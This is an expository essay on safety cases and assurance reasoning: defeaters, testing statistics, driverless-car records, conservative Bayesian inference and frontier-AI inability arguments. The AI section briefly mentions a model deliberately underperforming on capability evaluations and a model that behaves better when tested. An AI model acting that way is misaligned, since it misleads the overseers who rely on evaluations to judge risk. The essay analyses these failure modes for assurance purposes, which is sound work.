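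Goodenough and colleagues' main example is a keypad for entering settings on a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. The evidence is that a design review found no ambiguities and that the logs show no user errors. In both cases somebody looked for a problem and didn't find one, so they ask how that could have happened even if the markings were ambiguous. The reviewers might have followed a poor procedure or looked at an old design. The logs might be inaccurate, the trials too few, the users untypical or the conditions untypical. By the end of the example, the first four of these six doubts have been eliminated and the last two are still open.

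Goodenough and colleagues write this result as 4|6, read "4 out of 6", and insist that it is not a fraction. If engineers have eliminated every doubt they identified, the result is n|n, or total confidence. The figure doesn't measure how probable it is that the markings are clear. Goodenough and colleagues care mainly about the two remaining doubts, because engineers can then decide whether those are worth more work. This emphasis is right because the count has no stable meaning. Each doubt counts once, however serious, and splitting an eliminated doubt in two would turn 4|6 into 5|7 without any new evidence.

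### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) keep the usual positive argument that a system is safe and use defeaters to test it. They also want each reasoning step to be deductive, meaning that the claims below it guarantee the claim above it. An argument that goes through the hazards one by one therefore also needs a claim that the list of hazards is complete, supported by its own evidence. Safety-case writers who can't yet fill a gap can insert an unsupported claim that reads "something missing here" as a reminder.

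Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, gives two reasons for requiring deductive steps. First, reviewers can check a deductive step on its own, which matters because nobody can hold a large safety case in their head. Second, when premises merely suggest a conclusion, there is no good way to estimate the gap between them, because the missing information is presumably unknown.

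Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence discriminates between a claim and its opposite. Let P(E | C) be the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E | not C) the probability of seeing it if C is false. One measure of the weight of the evidence, which the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed, is:

[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

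This is zero for evidence that is equally likely either way, close to 1 for strong evidence in favour, and negative for evidence against.

Rushby calculates the weight of the testing evidence in his model of software testing and mathematical proof. A correct system passes the tests 98.5 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 33 per cent of the time, so passing has a weight of about 0.5. A system that passes is 99.5 per cent likely to be correct, but most of that confidence comes from his assumptions, which made it about 98.5 per cent likely before testing. If engineers start testing only when they are highly confident that the specification is testable, an incorrect system passes only 13 per cent of the time, and the weight rises to 0.76. Rushby admits that he made up the inputs. He recommends such exercises as a guide to choosing evidence, but doesn't think anyone needs to calculate the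 weight for a real system.

The last demand is that the argument be "indefeasibly sound". *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) defines this to mean that no credible new information would change the judgement that the argument is sound. Some doubts may remain. For example, a system designed to withstand two faults could still encounter three. The safety case can record this as a residual risk if its writers have examined it and think it small enough.

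Bloomfield and Rushby sort such doubts by the risk they pose. Whoever writes the safety case must eliminate or mitigate significant doubts. They can accept minor doubts but must keep track of the combined risk, because many minor risks can add up to a serious one. Negligible doubts pose too little risk to matter, even when there are many of the same kind.

This sorting matters a lot because Bloomfield and Rushby ignore residual doubts when they assess whether the argument is sound. They note that this is odd, since it means becoming confident that there are no faults by setting aside doubts that might expose some. They justify this by arguing that the remaining risk is insignificant, but for now they rely on expert judgement to estimate that risk.

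### One claim and three defeaters

Suppose the hospital pump's manufacturer claims that the bubble detector will stop the pump before a dangerous amount of air reaches a patient. The evidence is that technicians injected 1,000 bubbles into the tube and the detector stopped the pump every time. A reviewer raises three defeaters.

| Defeater | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Many tiny bubbles could slip past one at a time and add up to a dangerous amount. | Rebutting | Eliminated. The detector keeps a running total, and tests with tiny bubbles confirm that it works. |
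| The technicians may have tested an older detector. | Undermining | Eliminated. The serial numbers match the current model. |
| The technicians used water, and the detector's light sensor may work less well in the painkiller. | Undercutting | Unresolved. Nobody has tested it with the painkiller. |

Goodenough and colleagues would write this as 2|3. In Assurance 2.0, the open defeater makes the claim about the detector "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim that the pump is safe enough.

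Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish "unsupported" from "false". Suppose the detector misses some bubbles when the manufacturer tests it with the painkiller. The claim about the detector is then false, but the top-level claim is only unsupported. As in the battery example, a failed argument for safety doesn't prove danger. Thinking that it does is a mistake logicians call denying the antecedent.

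"Unsupported" therefore matches the verdict "undecided", but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that its practical meaning depends on the top-level claim. It means more work is needed if the claim is that the pump is safe, but it is equivalent in practice to "false" if the claim is that *this argument establishes* that the pump is safe.

The manufacturer could close the case by running the missing test, fitting a different sensor, or showing that the remaining risk is tiny. The case would also close, with less effort, if nobody thought of the painkiller. If the reviewer had raised only the first two defeaters, the same pump with the same tests would score 2|2, which means total confidence.

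### Is a lack of objections evidence?

Finding no unresolved objections is thus also a "not shown unsafe" finding, but about the argument instead of the pump. It means that nobody has shown the argument to be unsound, which could be because the argument is good or because nobody has read it closely.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to establish that a system is safe rather than that it is not unsafe. But they accept that nobody can know that a list of hazards is complete, so an argument step that goes through the list establishes only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe".

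The same problem affects eliminative argumentation, which tries to refute the claim that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues correctly point out that refuting this claim shows the system is not unsafe, which in classical logic is equivalent to its being safe. But a refutation has to cover every way the system could be unsafe, and eliminating the reasons on a list covers only those reasons. Goodenough's later slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015), describe an eliminative argument as one that "identifies all sources of doubt", but no one can tell from the argument alone whether it has identified them all.

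Bloomfield and colleagues give a simple example of how a list can fall short. An electrician installs a light, and the argument that it is OK rests on checks of the bulb, the switch and the wiring. A defeater is that one of them might work now but soon fail. The list included every component but left out part of what "OK" means, and checking the three components more carefully would never have revealed the mistake.

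How much a clean review tells us depends on how likely the reviewers were to find a serious flaw. One way to estimate this likelihood is to plant flaws in some safety cases and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose that 30 per cent of the safety cases a regulator receives have a serious flaw, and that its reviewers find 80 per cent of such flaws and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing in a new case, the probability that it is flawed drops from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent. If they find only 10 per cent of flaws, it drops to about 28 per cent, so their approval is almost no evidence that the case is sound. By the measure of weight above, a clean review scores 0.67 with the better reviewers and 0.05 with the worse ones. These figures assume that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Real flaws may well be harder to find, since whoever plants a flaw has to think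 of it first.

A second, independent search gives a rough estimate of how many defeaters remain unfound. Suppose one team finds ten genuine defeaters and another finds eight, with four in common. The second team found four of the first team's ten, which suggests that it finds about 40 per cent of all defeaters. Its eight would then imply a total of about 20. The two teams together have found 14, so about six remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if the teams think alike, because they will find and miss the same defeaters, and the large overlap will make the search look nearly complete.

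The third option is a systematic list of doubts, written before anyone knew what this particular safety case would say. Philosophers of argument have compiled such lists, including six standard questions for an argument from expert opinion, such as how credible the expert is. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly want specialists to develop general theories of subjects such as sound software testing, including everything that can go wrong with it, and to have those theories reviewed and reused across many safety cases. A developer can't quietly shorten such a list, but it will contain only the kinds of mistake that somebody has already made or imagined.

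Goodenough and colleagues, who defend these methods, accept that people can always think of further doubts, which they say newcomers find disturbing. But they argue that any safety case is open to revision when new information turns up, and that engineers have to decide at some point that they have considered enough. Writing down the doubts at least lets others see where the engineers stopped. Bloomfield and Rushby add that doubts can't stay hidden in deductive steps, because every gap has to appear as an explicit claim.

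Looking for defeaters is better than not looking, because a safety case without them would face the same unknown objections and nobody would have searched for them. It is less clear what a search that finds nothing proves. If a safety case explicitly claims that its hazard list is complete, reviewers know where to look, but they still have to find the missing hazard. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis and leave the method for another report. Their software can count the defeaters that developers and assessors have examined, as a sign of diligence, but a team can raise that number by listing trivial ones.

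### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, doubts that the people who write them will search hard for objections. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe has a reason to look for evidence that supports this belief and ignore the rest, a tendency called confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists this among Leveson's main criticisms, along with the complaints that firms write safety cases after finishing the design and treat them as paperwork. Writing late makes the bias worse, as with the "apologetic" safety cases that worry the Military Aviation Authority.

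In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some criticisms rest on false premises, such as the belief that firms only produce safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

In 2006 Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease published a catalogue of fallacies, drawing on real safety arguments. It includes the argument from ignorance, which treats the lack of evidence against a claim as proof that the claim is true. This is some evidence that engineers sometimes conclude that a system is safe because it hasn't been shown to be unsafe, but the catalogue doesn't show how common the mistake is.

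Hawkins tries to reduce the bias by changing when people raise objections. In his method, the authors stop after each level of the argument and list serious challenges to every part of it before they go on. People outside the team later review the result. He applies it to an insulin pump whose list of hazards contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The authors worry that users might modify the pump, and answer with tests showing that it is tamper-proof. They worry that nurses might not follow the instructions, and answer with training and audits. They also worry that the list of hazards is incomplete, and experience with earlier pumps shows that it omits allergic reactions to the materials.

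In Hawkins's example, the response is to add allergic reactions to the list of hazards, argue that a rigorous process produced the list, and set up a system for users to report new hazards. The reporting system is a good idea, but the missed allergy is evidence against the process, and a sceptical reviewer would want to know why it missed a hazard that people already knew about. The hazard was found through information from outside the project, not through the general worry that the list might be incomplete. This supports using independent reviewers more than it supports further self-criticism. Hawkins presents the example as an illustration and leaves testing the method on more complex systems to future work.

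### Arguing that the system is unsafe

A more radical remedy is to have someone argue the opposite conclusion. The idea of a "risk case" comes from Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft. He proposed the name as a replacement for "safety case" to make clear that these documents "are about managing risk, not assuming safety". Taken literally, a risk case argues that the system is unsafe, and its writers succeed by finding a danger.

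British defence authorities didn't adopt the idea and still require safety cases. Whatever their reasons, the decision makes logical sense, because a successful risk case shows that a system is unsafe, but a failed one shows only that its authors couldn't prove the danger. If risk cases replaced safety cases, the burden of proof would move from operators to critics, and an operator could fly an aircraft because critics had failed to prove it unsafe.

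The objection doesn't apply if the operator needs a safety case as well. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write a "countercase" against the top-level claim. This is easier than writing a safety case in one respect, since a single strong defeater is enough, just as an attacker needs only one weakness in a computer's security. They warn that a completely independent team might build an argument so different from the original that its defeaters are irrelevant, while a team that starts from the original argument may inherit its blind spots. They left it to later work to find out how useful countercases are.

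### Do safety cases work?

Nobody knows whether safety cases make systems safer than the alternatives would. Habli and colleagues, who are themselves safety-case researchers, call the evidence for their value "poor" and describe reports on large projects that used them as little more than detailed anecdotes. The main review of their effectiveness, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, drew on interviews and published literature, which contained very little systematic testing. Practitioners are often positive about safety cases, but they are reporting their own impressions of a method they have put a lot of work into. The same caution applies to eliminative argumentation. Bloomfield and colleagues mention practitioners who report using it successfully on real systems, which shows that it is workable but leaves open whether it catches more dangers.

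A proper trial of safety cases would be difficult because firms rarely publish them and no company will pay to assure the same system twice for comparison. Habli and colleagues think researchers should compare safety cases with another use of the same money, such as following detailed technical standards. They consider it pointless to test whether safety cases have any effect at all, because the money spent on them could go to other safety work. They want researchers to work out how safety cases are supposed to improve safety, watch engineers at work, and see which explanation fits best.

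Safety cases may help because writing them makes engineers understand their system better. Habli and colleagues observe that researchers often treat the manual work as a weakness, although it may be the source of the benefit. If so, automating the work could remove the benefit.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues share this worry about AI-drafted safety cases. In August 2026 they proposed that understanding should be an explicit, assessed component of decisions about frontier AI. Bloomfield and Rushby had already asked evaluators to end with a "sentencing statement" that describes their decision and their own understanding of the system. Assessing understanding goes further, because people can sign a statement without understanding much. An assessor might ask the decision-makers which premise they trust least and what would happen if it were false. People who can't answer can't credibly say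 that they looked for objections and found none, though good answers wouldn't show that the system was safe.

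## What failure-free tests and operation can show

Technicians injected 1,000 air bubbles into the hospital pump's tube, and the detector stopped the pump every time. Reviewers who accept that the test used the right detector and the right fluid may still wonder whether 1,000 bubbles are enough. Suppose the tolerance is one missed bubble in 1,000. A detector that misses slightly more often than that still has about a 37 per cent chance of catching all 1,000 bubbles, so the perfect score doesn't show that this detector meets its tolerance.

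### How many passes are enough

Let *p* be the probability that a system fails a single test. If *p* is the same for every test and the outcomes are independent, the system passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show that *p* is below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough tests that a system at the tolerance would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

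0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases takes 2,995 tests without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, it takes 4,603. At 95 per cent, the number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the tolerated failure rate. The tests also have to resemble real use, with easy and hard cases in the same proportions.

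Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that "95 per cent confidence" here means that software worse than the bound would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the software is good enough. Suppose only one in ten of a manufacturer's designs meets the bound, that those designs practically never fail, and that the other nine are just over it. After 2,995 passes, the probability that a design is one of the good ones is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69 per cent.

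### One result, read two ways

Suppose a system with a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 has passed all 300 of its tests. Its developer assumes that it is safe, looks for evidence against this, finds none, and reports that nothing suggests the system exceeds its tolerance. A regulator assumes that the system exceeds its tolerance and asks whether the 300 passes refute this. They don't, because the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability, the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, is about 1 in 100, or ten times the tolerance. A system with a failure probability five times the tolerance would pass all 300 tests 22 per cent of the time.

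Both readings are correct, and the verdict is "undecided". The mistake would be to treat the developer's reading as proof of safety.

Statisticians call the starting assumption the null hypothesis and keep it unless the results would be improbable if it were true. The choice of null hypothesis affects how much testing a developer will want to do. The table shows this effect for two systems with a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, using 95 per cent confidence whichever null hypothesis is chosen.

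| Number of tests | Chance that a system five times over the tolerance avoids being shown unsafe | Chance that a system ten times better than the tolerance is shown safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0% |
| 300 | 56% | 0% |
| 3,000 | under 1% | 74% |

A developer with a bad system does best to run ten tests and stop if the null hypothesis is that the system is safe. If the null hypothesis is instead that the system is dangerous, neither ten tests nor 300 will help the developer, even if the system is very good. The second assumption is hard on developers who can't run thousands of tests, but it rewards them for testing more.

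Medicine has had the same problem with clinical trials. In a 1995 note in the *British Medical Journal*, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland objected to calling a trial "negative" because it found no statistically significant difference between two treatments. They pointed out that a small trial can easily miss a real difference.

Non-inferiority trials deal with this by reversing the null hypothesis. To show that a new drug is about as good as an old one, researchers have to refute the assumption that it is worse by at least some margin. Suppose they choose a margin of five percentage points, and both drugs cure 90 per cent of patients in the trial. With 100 patients on each drug, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about eight points worse to eight points better. The difference isn't significant,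 but the new drug fails the test because it could still be more than five points worse. With 1,000 patients on each drug, the interval shrinks to about 2.6 points either way, and the new drug passes.

The researchers must fix the margin in advance, because otherwise they could look at the interval and choose a margin just outside it. A safety case needs a tolerance fixed in advance for the same reason.

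Reversing the null hypothesis doesn't protect against a bad trial. If the patients in both groups forget to take their pills, the two drugs will look alike, and the new one may pass. Similarly, a system can pass thousands of tests because they are too easy.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of an aircraft type, which means a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, report that this figure predates the 1990s debate about it and is still in the American and European rules.

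By the shortcut above, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. Flying day and night, one aircraft would need about 342,000 years and a thousand aircraft would need 342 years. Butler and Finelli's *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems* made the general point in 1993. Software could be much worse than the requirement and still pass any testing a manufacturer could afford.

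Bayesian statistics doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an assessor initially treats every hourly failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *k* hours without failure, the probability of another *m* hours without failure is (*k* + 1) / (*k* + *m* + 1). A million failure-free hours therefore give a 50 per cent chance of another million, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of another billion. An assessor can be confident about a period much longer than the record only if they were already confident for other reasons.

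For design faults, Western aviation authorities don't ask for a statistical demonstration and accept evidence that the manufacturer followed demanding development practices. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and for independent checks, including statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues find the nuclear approach more realistic, but they acknowledge that the nuclear case is easier, because a plant has several layers of protection and no single layer has to be nearly perfect. At the Sizewell B power station, the targets were one failure in 1,000 demands for the software-based protection system and one in 10,000 for its hardwired backup. Demonstrating even the stricter target with 99 per cent confidence takes only about 46,000 failure-free tests.

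### Driverless cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for driverless cars. The American average was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. That distance seemed far out of reach for years. *Certified Control* (2021) contrasted it with the 20 million miles that Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven by then.

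Waymo has now driven nearly that far. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or worse. Three months earlier, at about 220 million miles, it reported 94 per cent fewer of the more serious crashes, a reduction of 47. That implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

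The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the average rate in the RAND calculation, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the standard. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Waymo's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether the fleet meets this standard. Serious crashes are a reasonable guide to deaths, but using them this way requires a further premise about how the two are related.

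The record also covers only urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, which is fairer than using a national average but gives little evidence of how the cars would perform on a country road in snow. Quartz also reports that the research has passed peer review and that federal authorities receive the crash data, so readers don't have to trust the company alone for the figures.

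Waymo calls these data "retrospective validation" and says it uses a separate method to judge whether its cars are ready. It needs one because it had to decide whether to start driverless operation before it had data from the 270 million miles that followed.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Anyone who approves a system before it has a long record must rely partly on other evidence, such as how its developers designed and checked it. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results. The assessor gives a prior, a probability distribution over the system's possible failure rates, then updates it as the results come in.

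No one can honestly say how likely each possible failure rate is. Some guidance suggests choosing a mathematically convenient prior, but Bishop and colleagues object that the assessor can't justify the premises behind such a prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which dates from 2011, requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs. It then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs gives after the tests.

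Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, a demanding engineering goal, and wants to know whether it is below a less demanding bound *b*. If the system passes every test, the worst prior is easy to find. Among the rates up to ε, a clean record is least likely at ε itself, so the worst prior puts all of θ there. Among the rates above *b*, a clean record is most likely just above *b*, so the rest goes there. After *n* passes, the confidence that the rate is below *b* is at least:

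θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

For driverless cars, let *b* be the death rate with human drivers and ε a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the cars' death rate is no higher than ε needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that they match human drivers. This is a quarter of the RAND figure.

But it is bold to start with 90 per cent confidence that a new car is a hundred times safer than the average driver. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests getting part of that confidence from a separate safety system that doesn't use machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Bishop and colleagues are sceptical, because some hazards are hard to detect and nobody can estimate how well a safety monitor works independently of the car it monitors.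 Both points seem right. A simple monitor may justify high confidence that it will meet its specification, but not that the specification covers every way the car could kill someone.

Convenient priors can make a large difference to the result. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants a 99 per cent probability that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates: below one in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst case consistent with these probabilities requires 46,861 demands without a failure. The tenfold difference comes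 entirely from details of the uniform prior that the three probabilities leave out.

Earlier researchers had solved such problems one special case at a time. Salako and Muhammad's theorem covers any number of ranges and any number of failures. A single failure raises the two requirements in the example to 9,229 and 52,320 demands. With only two ranges, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it. Salako and Muhammad argue that this happens because the assessor's stated beliefs are too weak to rule out a terrible system, not because the method is too cautious. They are right, but the method gives a lower limit, not an estimate. It would be unreasonable to conclude that software with one failure in 100,000 demands nearly always fails.

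### When more passes lower confidence

All the calculations so far assume that the tests are independent. In 2022 Salako and Zhao studied what happens if an assessor isn't sure of this. Their model has two unknowns, the failure probability *p* and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals *p*, the tests are independent. If it is larger, the tests are positively correlated, and successes and failures tend to come in runs. In the extreme case, λ = 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the probability of a clean record is 1 − *p* however many tests are run.

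The table shows how much difference a little doubt can make. The assessor is 75 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to know whether it is below 1 in 10,000. These beliefs come from an example in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022). The figures are newly calculated using the paper's method. The last column assumes that the assessor also gives a 5 per cent probability to positive correlation.

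| Tests, all passed | Lowest confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Lowest confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

When the doubt is included, confidence peaks at about 90 per cent and then falls, so no amount of failure-free testing can meet a 95 per cent standard.

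This happens because a very long clean record is surprising even for a good system. Software that fails once in 100,000 demands has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300,000 tests in a row. But a clean record is almost certain if something about the tests prevents failures from showing up, so this explanation becomes relatively more likely as the passes accumulate. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are all too easy, a test generator that never produces the difficult inputs, and a checker that doesn't recognise failures. An AI model that behaves better when tested would have a similar effect.

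A long clean record would be no surprise if the software's chance of failure were much lower than 1 in 100,000, but the worst case leaves this possibility out because the assessor never gave it a probability. If the assessor were instead 75 per cent confident that the software had no faults, confidence would never fall. It would level off at about 94 per cent, because passing more tests can't show whether the software is free of faults or the tests can't detect them.

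Salako and Zhao also found the decline with complete priors that spread probability smoothly over all failure rates, so it isn't just a result of stating so few beliefs. It is still a worst case, and it means only that the assessor needs other evidence that the tests could have revealed a failure, not that a clean record is normally bad news.

A few failures can help build confidence in a system. If it fails occasionally and then passes again, the outcomes can't all be copies of the first one, and the checker evidently detects at least some failures. Confidence can then grow towards certainty with further passes, although the failures mean that many more passes are needed. Testers can get some of the same benefit without waiting for a real failure by deliberately breaking a copy of the software and checking that the tests detect the fault.

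### What operating records leave out

Records from real use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they can omit important details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can overrule a driverless car's planned movements. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. A log might record four failures in 50,000 decisions without giving their types, so an assessor couldn't tell whether the monitor missed four dangers or missed two and raised two false alarms, which are very different results. Salako and Muhammad find that claims based on such coarse records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the records conservatively.

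It can also be hard to tell whether a decision was a failure. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Someone has to reconstruct what the car and other road users would have done without the braking, and the answer depends on the model they use. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that these judgements are correct, so the real uncertainty is larger.

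A record also loses some of its value when the system moves to a new setting. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that has driven 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. Without any earlier record, the conservative confidence in its safety is 84 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 90 per cent. Further experience in the old setting then adds almost nothing, and the remaining doubt is mainly about whether the old setting is a good guide to the new one.

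### Building confidence from limited operation

Accident-free operation can still reduce the worst-case risk quickly. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider a new system that assessors are 80 per cent confident will have at most one accident per 100,000 missions. At worst, there is a 20 per cent chance that the system is certain to have an accident, so the expected risk on the first mission could be as high as one in five. After 1,000 missions without an accident, the worst-case risk falls to about 1 in 10,000, because a much more dangerous system would probably have had an accident by then.

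Bishop and colleagues (2022) proposed using this to decide how fast to expand a fleet. Operators start with a few vehicles, and each period without a mishap justifies a further period of operation. The assessor has to judge whether the fleet will get through the next period without a mishap, rather than whether its accident rate is below a tiny figure. In the simplest version, the assessor needs to state only the probability that the vehicles have no dangerous design faults. The table shows how large this probability must be for 95 per cent confidence that the next period will pass without a mishap.

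| Length of the next period, compared with past operation | Prior confidence needed that there are no dangerous faults |
|---|---|
| 100 times as long | 95% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| One fifth as long | 50% |
| One twenty-fifth as long | 7% |

With 92 per cent prior confidence, two months without a mishap justify another ten, for six times the mileage in total, if the fleet stays the same size. A growing fleet covers the same mileage in less time. If the manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, so reaching six times the mileage takes only √6, or about 2.45, times as long. A year without a mishap then justifies about 17 more months, compared with five more years for a fleet of constant size.

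Bishop and colleagues also simulate a fleet of five industrial vehicles that runs for two years before the manufacturer starts adding ten a month. The period for which they have 95 per cent confidence immediately drops to ten months. If the manufacturer instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never drops below about 15 months. An operator can therefore limit the risk by expanding more slowly.

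The method suits a heavy truck in a mine better than a car that millions of people will drive anywhere, because hardly anyone would give a high probability to such a car having no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues use an approximation for the car's early test driving, and they extend the method to assessors who have some confidence that the failure rate is below a small figure, but not that it is zero. The table also assumes that future conditions resemble past ones, so a major software update or a move to a new city could invalidate the calculation. 95 per cent confidence in the next period still allows a 5 per cent chance of a mishap. While the fleet is small, its record may justify letting it operate for another few months, even though its long-run accident rate remains uncertain.

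## What a search for dangerous AI capabilities can show

A firm with five driverless trucks can learn from their first few months of work, but a developer worried that its AI model could help someone attack a power grid wants to know before an attack happens. It therefore tests the model for the necessary skills before release. If the model does badly, the developer argues that it is safe because it couldn't cause the harm even if somebody wanted it to. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* called this argument "safety-through-incompetence" and reported that AI companies had relied on it for the past couple of years.

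*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four types of argument for increasingly powerful AI, starting with inability arguments like this one. Developers of more capable systems would have to argue that control measures prevent a catastrophe (control), that the system behaves well even though it could do great harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference).

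### From a low score to "cannot"

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the whole inability argument for cyber attacks. The argument begins with a risk model, which names an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the paper's example, a technical person who is not a security expert uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer wants to show that the AI can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher.

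Nobody can test that on a real power station, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that need similar skills. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. The pass mark is the score an apprentice would get. If the model scores below it, the table shows what the developer must add to reach the conclusion.

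| Claim | Premise needed to reach it from the row above |
|---|---|
| The model scored below the apprentice's level. | None. This is the test result. |
| The model cannot reach the apprentice's level in the exercises. | The testers made no serious mistakes and got the model to show its full ability. |
| The model cannot raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level in a real attack. | The exercises and the pass mark are a good guide to real attacks. |
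| The model poses no unacceptable risk from known types of attack. | The developer has examined the right attackers, attacks and targets. |
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. | The developer would notice new types of attack and respond in time. |

The developer has observed only the first row. The second row changes "did not" to "cannot", and Goemans and colleagues give two reasons why that step might fail. The testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have underperformed deliberately. Goemans and colleagues assume that there are no other important reasons, and they acknowledge that they have no evidence for this assumption.

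To show that the exercises are a good guide to real attacks, a developer can consult experts or run experiments with people of known skill. But volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation, and a developer keen to release a model has a reason to pick exercises the model is bad at.

The claim about known attacks assumes that a model that can't help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones, so developers test at least the easiest. This assumption is plausible for human attackers, but a model may fail at something people find easy and succeed at something they find hard. Some methods of attack are also secret, so the developer may not know which ones to test. The last row, on new types of attack, depends on the monitoring and shutdown arrangements, to which Barrett and colleagues gave an illustrative confidence of only 20 per cent.

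Goemans and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They write that the template "does not guarantee safety", and they call uncertainty about whether the analysis is complete perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. They also don't define "unacceptable" risk numerically, because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate an AI system against a numerical tolerance. Two readers could therefore accept every premise and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

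### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model has a dangerous capability. It runs a search with a sensitivity of 80 per cent, which means that the search would find the capability four times out of five if it were there. The search never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. If *d* is the initial probability of danger and *m* is the probability that the search misses a danger that is there, Bayes' theorem gives

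P(dangerous | nothing found) = *dm* / (*dm* + 1 − *d*) = 0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8%

The developer can therefore be about 95.2 per cent confident that the model lacks the capability. If nothing else could raise the risk above the tolerance, this narrowly meets a 95 per cent standard, and the model counts as shown safe.

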